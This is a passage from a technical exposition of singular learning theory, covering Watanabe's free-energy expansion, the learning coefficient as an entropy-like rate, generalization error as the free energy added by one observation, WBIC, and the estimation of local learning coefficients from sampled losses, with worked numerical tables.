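| n | a² + b², exact | a²b², exact | a²b², from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.85 | 1.23 | 1.59 |
| 10,000 | 9.45 | 3.01 | 3.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.06 | 4.96 | 5.10 |

The formula is correct to every digit in the table for a² + b², but for a²b² its error shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n. The double logarithm also makes λ hard to estimate from data. Between n = 10,000 and n = 1,000,000 the free energy of a²b² rises by 1.96, and dividing this by log 100 gives λ ≈ 0.43 instead of 0.5.

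### The typical excess loss

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) describes Bayesian inference as a competition between energy, which is the loss, and entropy, which is the Occam factor. The density of states makes this concrete. Parameters with K up to ε have prior mass V(ε), and each has a weight of at least exp(−nε), so together they contribute at least exp(−nε)V(ε) to Z*. The logarithm of this contribution is

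−nε + log V(ε)

For a² + b² at n = 100, it is −7.25 at ε = 0.001, −5.85 at ε = 0.01 and −12.54 at ε = 0.1. It is highest at ε = 0.01 because the smallest region has too little prior mass and the largest fits badly.

When V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the derivative of this expression is −n + λ/ε, so the maximum is at ε = λ/n. The typical excess loss is therefore about λ/n, and substituting it gives the λ log n term again. When m is above 1, the logarithm in V shifts the maximum slightly. For a²b² at n = 100, the maximum is at 0.0037 rather than at λ/n = 0.005.

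When λ is small, K varies widely around its typical value under the posterior. If m = 1, the posterior values of K follow a gamma distribution with mean λ/n and a standard deviation of 1/√λ times the mean. For a² + b², a tenth of the posterior mass has K below 0.11/n and another tenth has K above 2.3/n. With λ = 10,000, the standard deviation would be only 1 percent of the mean. Adding data lowers the typical loss but does not narrow the distribution relative to its mean.

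### The theorem for random data

In a real problem the energy comes from the empirical loss, which contains noise. Watanabe's theorem shows that, under suitable conditions, the noise affects neither of the logarithmic terms:

F = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R_n

Here w₀ is any parameter that minimizes the population loss, and R_n is a random quantity whose distribution converges as n grows. The 1999 papers proved the expansion for the average free energy when the model contains the true distribution, and *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (2001) gave a full-length account. Watanabe's 2009 book extended the result from the average to the free energy of an individual dataset. In 2010 Watanabe covered some cases in which the model does not contain the true distribution.

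The proof for the average compares the quenched free energy with the population one. Jensen's inequality already shows that the population free energy is an upper bound. For a lower bound, let K_n(w) be L_n(w) − L_n(w₀), the noisy version of K(w). Watanabe showed that

nK_n(w) ≥ nK(w) − A√(nK(w)) ≥ ½ [nK(w) − A²]

where A depends on the dataset but not on w, and the average of A² stays bounded. The second inequality uses only the fact that xy is at most (x² + y²)/2. The average free energy, measured from w₀, therefore lies between the population free energy at sample size n and the population free energy at sample size n/2 minus a constant. Halving n changes λ log n by only λ log 2, so the bounds differ by a bounded amount.

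In a regular model that contains the truth, Levine gives the limit of R_n as a constant minus half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom. For example, in the normal-mean model at n = 100, moving the sample mean from 0 to 0.2 lowered the free energy by 1.98, compared with a ½ log n term of 2.30. In singular models the limiting distribution is generally more complicated.

Watanabe's 2012 paper lists four conditions:

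- The set of parameters is closed and bounded, and analytic functions define its boundary.
- The prior is a nonnegative analytic function times a positive smooth one.
- The log-likelihood ratio f(x, w) = log[p(x|w₀)/p(x|w)] is analytic in w, with finite moments up to at least the sixth.
- Near the best parameters, the average of f² is at most a constant times K(w), which is the average of f.

The normal priors in the earlier examples violate the first condition because they cover the whole line, but direct integration gives the same kind of expansion. The third condition excludes networks of rectified linear units, whose output has a kink where a unit switches on.

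The fourth condition, relatively finite variance, limits the noise in nK_n(w) to order √(nK(w)). The noise therefore stays bounded as n grows in the region that matters, where nK(w) is of order λ. The condition always holds if the model contains the true distribution or is regular. Watanabe's 2010 paper, *Asymptotic Learning Curve and Renormalizable Condition in Statistical Learning Theory*, studies a related condition, "renormalizability", which can fail only when the model is singular and does not contain the true distribution.

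Suppose that two-dimensional observations come from a standard normal distribution, but the model only allows means on the unit circle, with a uniform prior over the angle w. Every angle has the same population loss, so K is zero everywhere and the population free energy is 0. In an actual sample, however, the mean of the observations lies slightly to one side of the origin, and angles on that side fit much better. Measured relative to a fixed angle, the average free energy is about −122 at n = 10,000, and its size grows roughly as √n, which no term of the form λ log n can describe.

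### Is the learning coefficient an entropy?

In physics, configurational entropy is the part of a material's entropy that comes from the number of ways to arrange its atoms. The counterpart of that number here is V(ε), and its logarithm is a microcanonical entropy, the logarithm of the share of states within a given range of energy. The learning coefficient λ is not itself this entropy, although a small λ means that many parameter settings fit the data almost equally well. At ε = 0.0001, log V(ε) is −2.88 for a²b² and −9.45 for a² + b².

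The learning coefficient λ is the rate at which this entropy falls as log ε decreases, so it is not itself an entropy. Each time ε shrinks by a factor of ten, log V(ε) decreases by about 2.3λ, ignoring the logarithmic factor in V(ε). Learning from n samples reduces the entropy by λ log n, where λ does not depend on n.

The difference matters in practice because a model with a lower λ can have less volume. For example, a single parameter w with K = 1,000,000w² and a uniform prior from −1 to 1 has λ = ½, half that of a² + b², but its V(0.0001) is 0.00001, about an eighth of the value for a² + b². Its population free energy stays above that of a² + b² until n reaches about 785,000. Until then, the constant term, which asymptotic comparisons usually drop, determines which free energy is lower. Murfet and Troiani similarly warn in *Programs as Singularities* (2025) that the learning coefficient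 is a starting point and "not the complete story".

The entropy defined earlier, which is the negative of the divergence from posterior to prior, is a third quantity. For a² + b² at n = 100, log V(1/n) is −4.85 and the entropy of the population posterior is −3.85. Both fall as −λ log n in this example, so they stay about 1 nat apart.

The entropy term can also be read as a code length. In a regular model, Balasubramanian's count of distinguishable distributions grows as n^(d/2), so specifying one of them takes (d/2) log n nats plus a constant. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues show in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) that singular models can be far more compressible, with a code length whose leading term is λ log n. On the square, the region where K ≤ 0.0001 holds one part in 18 of the prior mass when K = a²b² and one part in 12,700 when K = a² + b².

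LaMont and Wiggins use both terms differently. They match the prior to the density of states, so their density gives the prior mass per unit of parameter, whereas v(ε) gives the prior mass per unit of loss. v(ε) is closer to the density of states in physics, which counts states at a given energy. Two models with the same uniform prior have the same density of states in LaMont and Wiggins's sense, even if their learning coefficients differ. LaMont and Wiggins also define the learning coefficient as 2λ, so that it equals the number of parameters in a regular model.

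### Where the comparison with matter breaks down

Doubling the amount of a gas at fixed temperature and density doubles both its energy and its entropy. Doubling a dataset also doubles the energy nL_n(w), but it adds only λ log 2 to the entropy term λ log n in the free energy. An extra loss of 0.01 nats per observation raises the free energy by 1 nat at n = 100 and by 10,000 nats at n = 1,000,000. Over the same range, the increase from an extra unit of λ grows only from 4.6 to 13.8 nats.

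A better physical comparison is a small system being cooled. LaMont and Wiggins show that the entropy of a free particle confined to a d-dimensional box falls as (d/2) log β. This matches a regular model if n plays the role of β. The number of dimensions stays fixed as the temperature drops, just as the number of parameters stays fixed as the data accumulate.

Another difference is that a modeler chooses the prior, whereas experiments can measure a physical system's density of states. The choice of prior often has little effect on λ. Any two priors that are bounded, and bounded away from zero, on the same parameter set give the same λ and m, and only the constant term differs. Watanabe proved that λ is at most d/2 for every positive prior when the model contains the truth.

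A prior that vanishes at the best parameters can change λ. Jeffreys' prior vanishes at singularities, and Watanabe proved that λ is then at least d/2. For the normal distribution with mean w³, Jeffreys' prior on the interval from −1 to 1 is proportional to w². The exponent h becomes 2, so λ rises from 1/6 under the uniform prior to (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2, the regular value. The prior mass with K ≤ 0.0001 falls from 0.24 to 0.014. Only the prior differs between the two cases, so λ is not a property of the network alone.

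Thermodynamics usually relies on the limit of an infinitely large system, where fluctuations become negligible and quantities such as the energy per particle take definite values. The replica calculations of 1992 used a limit of this kind. According to Watanabe's 2024 review, a thermodynamic limit is possible for homogeneous models, such as one whose output is the inner product of inputs and weights, but may not exist for layered networks with complicated singularities. The review leaves the study of very large networks without such a limit as an open problem.

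Watanabe's theorem instead keeps the model fixed while n goes to infinity. It does not specify how large n must be, so it cannot guarantee that λ log n is accurate for a network with more weights than training examples.

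## The 1990s to 2009: generalization error as the free energy added by one more data point

The free energy measures how well a model accounts for a whole dataset, but the usual purpose of learning is to predict new observations. At β = 1, the average error in predicting the next observation exactly equals the average increase in free energy from adding that observation, minus a constant that does not depend on the model. Combined with Watanabe's λ log n term for the free energy, this identity suggests that the error shrinks as λ/n, but subtracting the approximate free energies at n and n + 1 observations is not enough to prove it.

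### The ratio of two evidences

A Bayesian predicts a new observation x by averaging p(x|w) over the posterior:

p(x|data) = ∫ p(x|w) φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)) dw / Zₙ

Here Zₙ is the evidence for the first n observations. If x is the observation that actually comes next, Xₙ₊₁, its probability joins the other n factors of the likelihood, and the numerator becomes the evidence for n + 1 observations. Therefore

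−log p(Xₙ₊₁|data) = −log(Zₙ₊₁/Zₙ) = Fₙ₊₁ − Fₙ

For example, with a uniform prior on a coin's bias, the evidence is 1/4 for three heads in a row and 1/5 for four. After three heads, the predicted probability of a fourth is 4/5, and seeing it raises the free energy by log(5/4), or 0.22 nats.

Now average over the next observation. Its expected log loss is the entropy S of the true distribution, which no predictor can avoid, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the prediction. This divergence is the Bayes generalization error, Bₙ. Averaging over datasets as well gives

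⟨Bₙ⟩ = ⟨Fₙ₊₁⟩ − ⟨Fₙ⟩ − S

If we measure energy relative to the true distribution, S drops out. The identity holds at every sample size, for regular and singular models, and whether or not the model contains the true distribution.

### From code lengths to learning curves

Summing the increments from the first observation shows that Fₙ is the total log loss of a forecaster who predicts each observation from the earlier ones. It is also a code length, because an ideal code uses −log p nats for an outcome of probability p, and a receiver who updates the same posterior can decode the message. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2011), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, cite 1984 papers by Philip Dawid and Jorma Rissanen for this interpretation. *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions* shows that when the true parameter is drawn from the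 prior, the expected sum of the generalization errors equals the mutual information between the parameter and the data.

Neural network theorists were interested in the free energy added by a single data point. The probability that Levin and colleagues used to measure generalization is a ratio of successive evidences. In *Four Types of Learning Curves*, Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992) combined a Bayesian approach with the annealed approximation. They found that the error of a deterministic machine trained on n noiseless examples falls as 1/n if only one parameter is correct, and as 1/n² if the correct parameters fill a region of positive volume. If the examples are noisy, the machine's error falls only as 1/√n.

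*A universal theorem on learning curves* proves that the average predictive entropy of a noiseless yes-or-no machine with d parameters falls as d/n, whatever its architecture. The identity makes this plausible because, for such a machine, Z is the prior mass of the parameters that fit every example, and this mass typically shrinks as n^(−d). Then −log Z grows as d log n, and one more example increases it by d/n.

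For regular models with noise, the coefficient is half as large. Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, found that if the model contains the true distribution, the maximum-likelihood parameter has an average loss d/(2n) above the minimum on new data and d/(2n) below it on the training data. They obtained similar relations for Bayesian learning. In 1999 Watanabe cited their paper for the increment identity, which he applied to singular models.

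### Why λ log n does not immediately give λ/n

If the average free energy were exactly λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant, then one more observation would add approximately

λ/n − (m − 1)/(n log n)

In a regular model the first term is d/(2n). In the two-weight model, where λ = ½ and m = 2, the second term still lowers the error multiplied by n from 0.50 to 0.39 at n = 10,000.

Many presentations take this step directly. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), for instance, goes from a free energy of λ log n with a remainder smaller than log n to a generalization error of λ/n with a remainder smaller than 1/n. But a small remainder can still change a lot from one n to the next. Suppose that the average free energy, measured from the truth, were log k whenever n lay between k² and (k + 1)² − 1. It would get ever closer to ½ log n as n grew. But observations 101 to 120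 would add nothing, and observation 121 would add log(11/10), or 0.095, more than twenty times the expected 0.004.

An expansion of the free energy therefore fixes only the average rate. If the remainder converges, the errors between n and 2n must add up to about λ log 2. If n⟨Bₙ⟩ has a limit, that limit must be λ. This is why Watanabe stated the λ/n law in 1999 only on the condition that the generalization error has an expansion. The same limitation applies to regular models. In *Comment on Article by Sancetta*, Clarke (2012) noted that a cumulative error of (d/2) log n only "suggests" individual errors of d/(2n), verified this for the normal model and sketched a proof for the general case.

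Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, states the two results as separate theorems. The second, that n⟨Bₙ⟩ converges to λ, needs an extra condition that limits how often the log-likelihood ratio takes extreme values. Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, proves the limit under different moment conditions, without subtracting free energies. The argument starts from f(x, w), the logarithm of the true probability of x divided by p(x|w). The Bayes generalization error is the average over x of −log of the posterior average of exp(−f). Near the best parameters f is small, so expanding to second order gives

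Bₙ ≈ (posterior average of K) − ½ (posterior variance of f, averaged over x)

Resolution of singularities then gives the limits of both terms. The first term tends to λ + ν and the second to ν when each is multiplied by n and averaged over datasets, where ν is the singular fluctuation. Their difference, scaled and averaged the same way, therefore tends to λ.

In the same paper's simulations, four singular models large enough to contain the truth had average errors between 0.0284 and 0.0350. The theoretical values ran from 0.027 to 0.034, so the measured errors were 3 to 5 percent higher than predicted. According to the paper, the law can fail if the prior vanishes at the true parameter faster than any power, as exp(−1/w²) does at w = 0. In the normal-mean model, that prior makes the free energy grow as √n, and the error falls only as 1/√n.

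### The normal-mean model, one observation at a time

With the true mean at 0, the average free energy of the normal-mean model is ½ log(n + 1) − n/(2(n + 1)). Its increment is

⟨Bₙ⟩ = ½ log[(n + 2)/(n + 1)] − 1/(2(n + 1)(n + 2))

At n = 100 this is 0.004926 − 0.000049 = 0.00488. The prediction for the next observation is a normal distribution with mean nx̄/(n + 1) and variance (n + 2)/(n + 1), and calculating its average divergence from the true distribution directly also gives 0.00488.

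| n | Exact error | λ/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0397 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.00488 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.000499 | 0.0005 |

Before any data, the error is 0.097, so the first observation makes the next prediction worse on average. The prior happens to be centered on the true mean, and a single noisy observation pulls the prediction away from it.

### What the identity needs

The data must be independent draws from one source. If the observations depend on one another, the ratio of evidences still gives the predicted probability of the next observation, but the unavoidable part of the loss is no longer a constant S. If the source changes after observation n, the next increase in free energy includes the added loss from that change, which cannot be inferred from the earlier free energies.

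The averages matter because a single increment is mostly noise, so adding one point to one dataset is not enough to estimate the generalization error. In the normal-mean model at n = 100, the increment measured relative to the true distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.1, roughly twenty times its mean, and is often negative.

This identity requires the inverse temperature β to be 1. For a tempered posterior, Zₙ₊₁/Zₙ is the posterior average of p(Xₙ₊₁|w)^β, whereas the prediction is the posterior average of p(Xₙ₊₁|w). Suppose β = ½ and the posterior is split equally between two parameters, under which a coin lands heads with probability 0.25 and 0.81. The predicted probability of heads is 0.53. The ratio of partition functions is 0.70 for heads and 0.65 for tails. These ratios add up to 1.35, so they are not probabilities. At other temperatures, the generalization error depends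 on ν as well as λ.

Finally, the λ/n law applies only to predictions that average over the whole posterior. In the normal-mean model at n = 100, a single parameter drawn at random from the posterior has an average error of 0.00985, twice the Bayesian error, in line with the general value of (λ + ν)/n. The error of the maximum-likelihood parameter also follows a 1/n law, but Wei and Lau point out that its coefficient in a singular model can be much larger than λ. Ordinary training produces a single parameter setting, so the λ/n law does not directly describe the trained network's error.

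### Leave-one-out cross-validation

The identity adds a point, but one can equally remove one. LaMont and Wiggins do this in their average energy U, the change in −log Z from a single observation. Any of the n observations could be the one removed, so they average over all of them:

U = (1/n) Σ [−log Z(all data) + log Z(all data except Xᵢ)]

Each bracket is the log loss on Xᵢ of a model trained on the other observations, so U is exactly the leave-one-out cross-validation score. A smooth derivative with respect to n would only approximate U. For the normal-mean model at n = 100, the derivative of the average free energy is 0.00490, while adding the 100th observation increases the average free energy by 0.00493 and adding the 101st increases it by 0.00488.

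The score's expected value is S plus the generalization error at n − 1 observations, as Watanabe notes in the 2024 review. With 101 observations from the normal-mean model, the score averages 1.4189 + 0.0049 = 1.4238 nats. A modeler can calculate the score, unlike the increment identity, which involves unknown future data.

Removing Xᵢ divides the integrand of Z by p(Xᵢ|w), so the bracket equals the logarithm of the posterior average of 1/p(Xᵢ|w). One set of posterior samples is therefore enough for every i, and there is no need to refit the model n times. But the average can be unstable if one observation strongly influences the fit, because a few sampled parameters that give that observation a tiny probability then dominate.

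### Why the lowest free energy may not predict best

A model that starts badly can have the higher free energy long after it has become the better predictor, because F includes every error since the first observation. Van Erven and colleagues call this the catch-up phenomenon. One of their examples compares two models of normal data with variance 1. The first fixes the mean at 0, and the second estimates it. Suppose that the true mean is 0.1 and that the second model has a standard normal prior. With energy measured from the truth, the averages are:

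| n | F, mean fixed | F, mean estimated | Next error, mean fixed | Next error, mean estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.0050 | 0.0398 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 0.0050 | 0.0049 |
| 300 | 1.50 | 2.36 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 2.96 | 0.0050 | 0.0005 |

The model that estimates the mean predicts better from n = 98 onward. By then its average free energy is 1.32 nats higher than that of the fixed-mean model, and the gap does not close until n = 529. At n = 300 the average free energies still favor the fixed-mean model by odds of about 2.4 to 1, although its error on the next data point is three times as large.

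The delay can be much longer if the models differ more in size. Van Erven and colleagues predicted the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* one character at a time, using either the previous character or the previous two. The smaller model was about 7,200 bits ahead after 26,000 characters. The larger one predicted better from then on but did not catch up until around character 58,000, so for some 32,000 characters the evidence favored the worse predictor. To shorten the delay, they used a prior over sequences of models, which allows the best model to change as the data accumulate. With this prior, the predictions for this text switched to the larger model almost as soon as it began to predict better.

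The prior has a similar effect, because it influences the early errors most. If the prior on the estimated mean has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the free energy at n = 300 rises by 2.29 nats, while the next error stays at 0.0017. With this wider prior, the evidence favors the fixed mean until n is about 1,060. In the limit of an infinitely wide prior, the evidence always favors the fixed mean, however poorly that mean fits the data. Statisticians call this the Lindley-Bartlett paradox.

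LaMont and Wiggins propose to avoid the paradox by choosing the prior so that −log Z approximately equals n times the predictive loss. For a regular model and a large sample, −log Z is then the lowest total training loss plus d, which is the Akaike information criterion, an estimate of predictive performance. But this prior changes with n and no longer has total weight one, so Z is not a probability of the data and the sequential interpretation is lost.

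Within one singular model, the region with the lowest free energy can also differ from the region that predicts best. Watanabe shows that for large n the posterior favors the region with the lowest nL + λ log n, where L is the lowest population loss in the region and λ is its learning coefficient. A posterior confined to that region would have an expected loss of about L + λ/n on the next observation. If one region's L is 0.01 nats lower than another's and its λ is 2 higher, it predicts better once n exceeds 200, but the posterior does not favor it until n is about 1,460.

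*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* takes the link between λ and generalization error as evidence that flatter regions of the loss generalize better. For Bayesian prediction, that follows if the regions have the same L. In the example, the flatter region predicts worse for every n above 200, yet for more than a thousand of those values of n it also has the higher posterior probability.

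## 2013 to 2023: average energy and the failure of equipartition

The free energy depends on the inverse temperature β and the sample size. Its derivative with respect to β is the posterior average of the total energy nL_n(w). For regular models, the equipartition rule from nineteenth-century physics predicts how far this average lies above the minimum, using only the number of parameters. The rule fails in singular models, where the learning coefficient λ replaces half the number of parameters. Since 2013, researchers have used the corrected rule to estimate free energies and learning coefficients from sampled losses.

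### Half a unit of temperature per direction

A weight on a spring of stiffness k has energy kx²/2 when it is a distance x from its rest position. At temperature T its position follows a normal distribution with variance T/k, so its average energy is (k/2)(T/k) = T/2. The stiffness cancels because a stiffer spring moves less. Every other quadratic term in an energy also adds T/2 to the average energy. An atom in a gas has three components of velocity and therefore an average kinetic energy of 3T/2.

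The same calculation applies to a regular model with d parameters. Near the best parameter, the excess energy is

nK(w) ≈ (n/2)(h₁u₁² + ... + h_d u_d²)

where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and the uᵢ are displacements along its eigenvectors. If the prior is nearly constant across the width of the posterior, the tempered posterior makes each uᵢ normal with variance 1/(βnhᵢ). Each direction then contributes 1/(2β), for a total of d/(2β), or d/2 units of temperature. In the normal-mean model at n = 100 and β = 1, the average energy above the best-fitting parameter was 0.495. The missing 0.005 comes from the prior, which makes the posterior slightly narrower.

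### λ units of temperature

The density of states gives a rule that also covers singular models. Under the population posterior, the probability of a loss level K = t is proportional to v(t) exp(−βnt). If v(t) is proportional to t^(λ−1), the average of nK is

n ∫ t^λ exp(−βnt) dt / ∫ t^(λ−1) exp(−βnt) dt = (1/β) Γ(λ + 1)/Γ(λ) = λ/β

So the average energy is λ units of temperature, which equals d/2 in a regular model.

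For K = w⁴, λ is ¼, and the average energy is half that of a quadratic minimum, because a flatter minimum has more of its volume at almost zero energy. At n = 10,000 and β = 1, 35 percent of the posterior for w⁴ has a total energy below 0.01, compared with 11 percent for w². The posterior for w⁴ is still much wider, with a standard deviation of 0.058, compared with 0.007 for w².

Integration by parts gives the same result. For any energy E(w) that is large at the edges of a flat prior, the average of w times dE/dw equals T. If E is proportional to w², then w dE/dw is 2E, so E averages T/2. If E is proportional to w⁴, then w dE/dw is 4E, so E averages T/4.

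| K near its minimum | Parameters | Equipartition, d/2 | Actual limit, λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| w⁴ | 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| w¹⁶ | 1 | ½ | 1/16 |
| a²b⁴ | 2 | 1 | ¼ |
| (ab + c)² + a²b⁴ | 3 | 3/2 | ¾ |
| w for w ≥ 0, infinite below | 1 | ½ | 1 |

*The Local Learning Coefficient* gives the examples with λ = 1/16 and with loss a²b⁴. The first comes from a regression model in which a single parameter mixes two functions with weights w⁸ and 1 − w⁸. The three-parameter loss comes from the small neural network whose singularity Watanabe resolved. In the last row, λ exceeds d/2, which is possible because the loss is not smooth at its minimum. Similarly, the gravitational energy of a gas atom rises in proportion to its height above the ground, so it averages T instead of T/2.

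### The slow limit of a²b²

When the multiplicity m is above 1, the average energy approaches λ/β very slowly. Let K = a²b² with a uniform prior on the unit square. The product s = ab has density −log s between 0 and 1, so at β = 1

Z = ∫ (−log s) exp(−ns²) ds

Substituting s = x/√n splits the logarithm into ½ log n and −log x. For large n, both remaining integrals have known values, and

Z ≈ (√π/4) n^(−1/2) (log n + 1.96)

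The constant 1.96 is 2 log 2 plus Euler's constant, 0.577. The average of K is minus the derivative of log Z with respect to n, so

n × (average of K) ≈ ½ − 1/(log n + 1.96)

| n | Average energy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.44 |

The average approaches ½ but does not reach 0.49 until n is about 10⁴². At other temperatures, nβ replaces n in the logarithm. At nβ = 10, the value Gordon and colleagues used for their largest model, the formula gives 0.27, slightly more than half of λ.

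The correction also depends on the prior. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, solves the same loss exactly for a normal prior. If the prior has standard deviation h in each direction, the correction is approximately −1/(log(16nβh⁴) − 0.58). At nβ = 10,000, the average energy is 0.41 units of temperature for h = 1 and 0.43 for h = 2.

### The free energy from a single temperature

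Write F(β) for −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−βnL_n(w)) dw. At β = 0 this is zero, because the prior has total weight one, and at β = 1 it is the Bayes free energy. Its derivative is the average energy, so

F = ∫ (posterior average of nL_n at β) dβ, for β from 0 to 1

This method, thermodynamic integration, replaces one very difficult integral with averages that a sampler can estimate, but it needs samples at many temperatures. For the normal-mean model at n = 100 with a sample mean of exactly 0, the average energy exceeds the energy at the true parameter by 50 at β = 0, 25 at β = 0.01, 4.5 at β = 0.1 and 0.5 at β = 1. Integrating this excess from β = 0 to 1 gives 2.31, the free energy found earlier, and more than half of it comes from β between 0 and 0.1.

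Watanabe found a shortcut, the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), published in a journal in 2013. The average energy falls steadily as β rises, so it equals the free energy at exactly one β between 0 and 1. Except very close to β = 0, the excess energy is about λ/β, and integrating this from roughly 1/n to 1 gives λ log n. Setting λ/β equal to λ log n gives β = 1/log n, which does not depend on the model because λ cancels. WBIC is therefore the posterior average of nL_n at this β, and calculating it doesn't require λ or the true distribution.

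The table compares WBIC with the exact free energy for the normal-mean model and for the two-weight model, whose observations have mean ab. The priors are standard normal, the sample mean is 0, and energy is measured relative to the true distribution.

| n | Normal mean: F | Normal mean: WBIC | Two weights: F | Two weights: WBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.31 | 2.20 | 1.41 | 1.35 |
| 10,000 | 4.61 | 4.60 | 3.15 | 3.52 |
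| 1,000,000 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 5.10 | 5.82 |

In the two-weight model, the gap between WBIC and the free energy grows with n. Because m = 2, the free energy contains a −log log n term where WBIC has only a constant. The theorem guarantees only that the gap is small compared with λ log n at very large n.

WBIC also omits most of the effect of the prior. Increasing the standard deviation of the prior on the normal mean from 1 to 10 raises the free energy at n = 100 from 2.31 to 4.61, but raises WBIC only from 2.20 to 2.30. WBIC is therefore a poor way to compare priors, or models whose priors differ greatly in width.

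Watanabe proved that randomness in the data can add another error, making WBIC differ from nL_n(w₀) + λ log n by a random term of order √(λ log n/2). This term vanishes in regular models and some singular ones, but it may not vanish for the three-parameter network with λ = ¾. At n = 10,000 its standard deviation could be as large as 1.9, while λ log n is 6.9.

### Estimating λ near a trained network

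The same rule gives an estimate of λ. If the excess energy is λ/β, multiplying it by β leaves λ. Edmund Lau and coauthors applied this to neural networks in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). A large network has many minima with different degrees of flatness, so they defined a local learning coefficient, the exponent of the volume law in a small region around one minimum w\*. Their estimator is

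λ̂(w\*) = nβ [(average of L_n near w\*) − L_n(w\*)], with β = 1/log n

The average is over a distribution proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w\*|²). The second term in the exponent keeps the samples close to w\*. The samples come from a sampler that takes noisy gradient steps, and how well it reaches equilibrium is a separate question.

The tether affects the answer. Along a direction in which the loss is quadratic with curvature h, the estimator returns

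½ × nβh/(nβh + γ)

With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, this contribution is 0.45 for a direction with curvature 1 and 0.045 for one with curvature 0.01, although each adds ½ to the true λ. In 1992, MacKay counted "well-determined" parameters by adding up similar fractions. Lau and coauthors conjecture that the tethered distribution gives the correct local coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but leave the proof to future work. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* applies the same formula to transformers, the networks behind language models, and treats both β and γ as settings to choose.

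The best evidence for the estimator comes from deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in succession and whose learning coefficients are known exactly. Lau and coauthors obtained accurate estimates for networks with up to 100 million parameters, including at minima found by ordinary training. *From Global to Local* (2025) provides a benchmark of such networks for comparing samplers, with some parameters at which the local coefficient equals that of the whole model and others at which it may be larger. For most nonlinear networks nobody knows the true λ, so Lau and coauthors recommend comparing estimates between similar models instead of relying on their absolute size.

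### The reference loss

The estimator subtracts the reference loss L_n(w\*) and multiplies the difference by nβ, which also multiplies any error in L_n(w\*). With 60,000 training examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 5,450, so an error of 0.001 nats in the reference loss changes the estimate by about 5.5.

Even in the normal-mean model, the estimate of λ depends on which loss we subtract. At n = 100 and β = 1/log n, it averages 0.48 if we subtract the loss of the best-fitting parameter and 0.37 if we subtract the loss of the true parameter. The two total energies differ by ½ on average, the usual d/2 for a regular model that contains the true distribution. Watanabe warns that the difference can be much larger in singular models, so the maximum-likelihood loss is a poor substitute for L_n(w₀) there. Because the difference stays bounded as n grows, its effect on the estimate shrinks only as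 1/log n.

Larger errors occur when w\* is not a minimum. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a negative estimate means the sampler spent much of its time at losses below L_n(w\*). Cai works out the case of an exactly linear loss with slope g, where the samples drift downhill until the tether holds them. The estimator then returns −(nβ)²|g|²/γ, which depends on the slope and the tether and is unrelated to a learning coefficient.

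Replacing L_n(w\*) with the lowest loss the sampler encounters can inflate the estimate if the loss measurements are noisy. In Cai's simulation with K = w² and nβ = 10,000, the estimate averaged 11.0 instead of about 0.5. The lowest of many noisy measurements was about 0.001 below the true minimum, which added about 10. With the exact minimum as the reference, the estimate was 0.53.

Cai then trained five small networks to recognize handwritten digits and calculated the estimate with three different references:

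| Training epoch | Loss of the current network | Lowest loss sampled around it | Lowest loss sampled around the final network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 503 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 91 |

Between epochs 40 and 100, the estimate rises in the first column and falls in the other two, so the apparent direction of the trend depends on the choice of reference. These networks were still learning, so the rule that average energy equals λ/β did not apply to them.

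Two methods do not require the reference loss. Watanabe showed that one can sample at two temperatures and divide the difference in average energy by the difference in temperature. In the normal-mean model at n = 100, using β = 1/log n and β = 1.5/log n gives an estimate of 0.46. Cai uses the variance of the energy, which does not change when a constant such as the reference loss is subtracted.

### Learning capacity

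Energy divided by temperature is a heat capacity. LaMont and Wiggins defined a statistical version of it with 1/n as the temperature. With U for their average energy, the expected loss on a new data point, the learning capacity is

C = −n² × (derivative of U with respect to n)

If U equals a constant plus λ/n, then C = λ. Their formula for singular models, γ/2, gives the same value, since γ is their symbol for 2λ. They derived it by differentiating Watanabe's expansion twice, but the expansion alone does not justify this step.

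They were interested in cases where the capacity departs from d/2. Physicists know many such cases. Hydrogen molecules, for example, stop rotating when the gas is cooled to about 50 kelvin, because the remaining thermal energy is too small to reach the first rotating quantum state. The rotations then stop contributing to the heat capacity, and physicists say they have frozen out.

In the first statistical example, a normal distribution has d unknown means with a normal prior. Let n₀ be the variance of a single observation divided by the variance of the prior, so that the prior carries as much information as n₀ observations. Averaged over true means drawn from the prior, the capacity is

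C = d / [2(1 + n₀/n)²]

For one parameter and n₀ = 100, this is 0.004 at n = 10, 0.125 at n = 100, 0.41 at n = 1,000 and 0.49 at n = 10,000. At small n the prior determines the parameter and more data hardly improve the predictions. LaMont and Wiggins compare this to the atoms of a gas, whose positions add nothing to its heat capacity because the container's walls determine their range.

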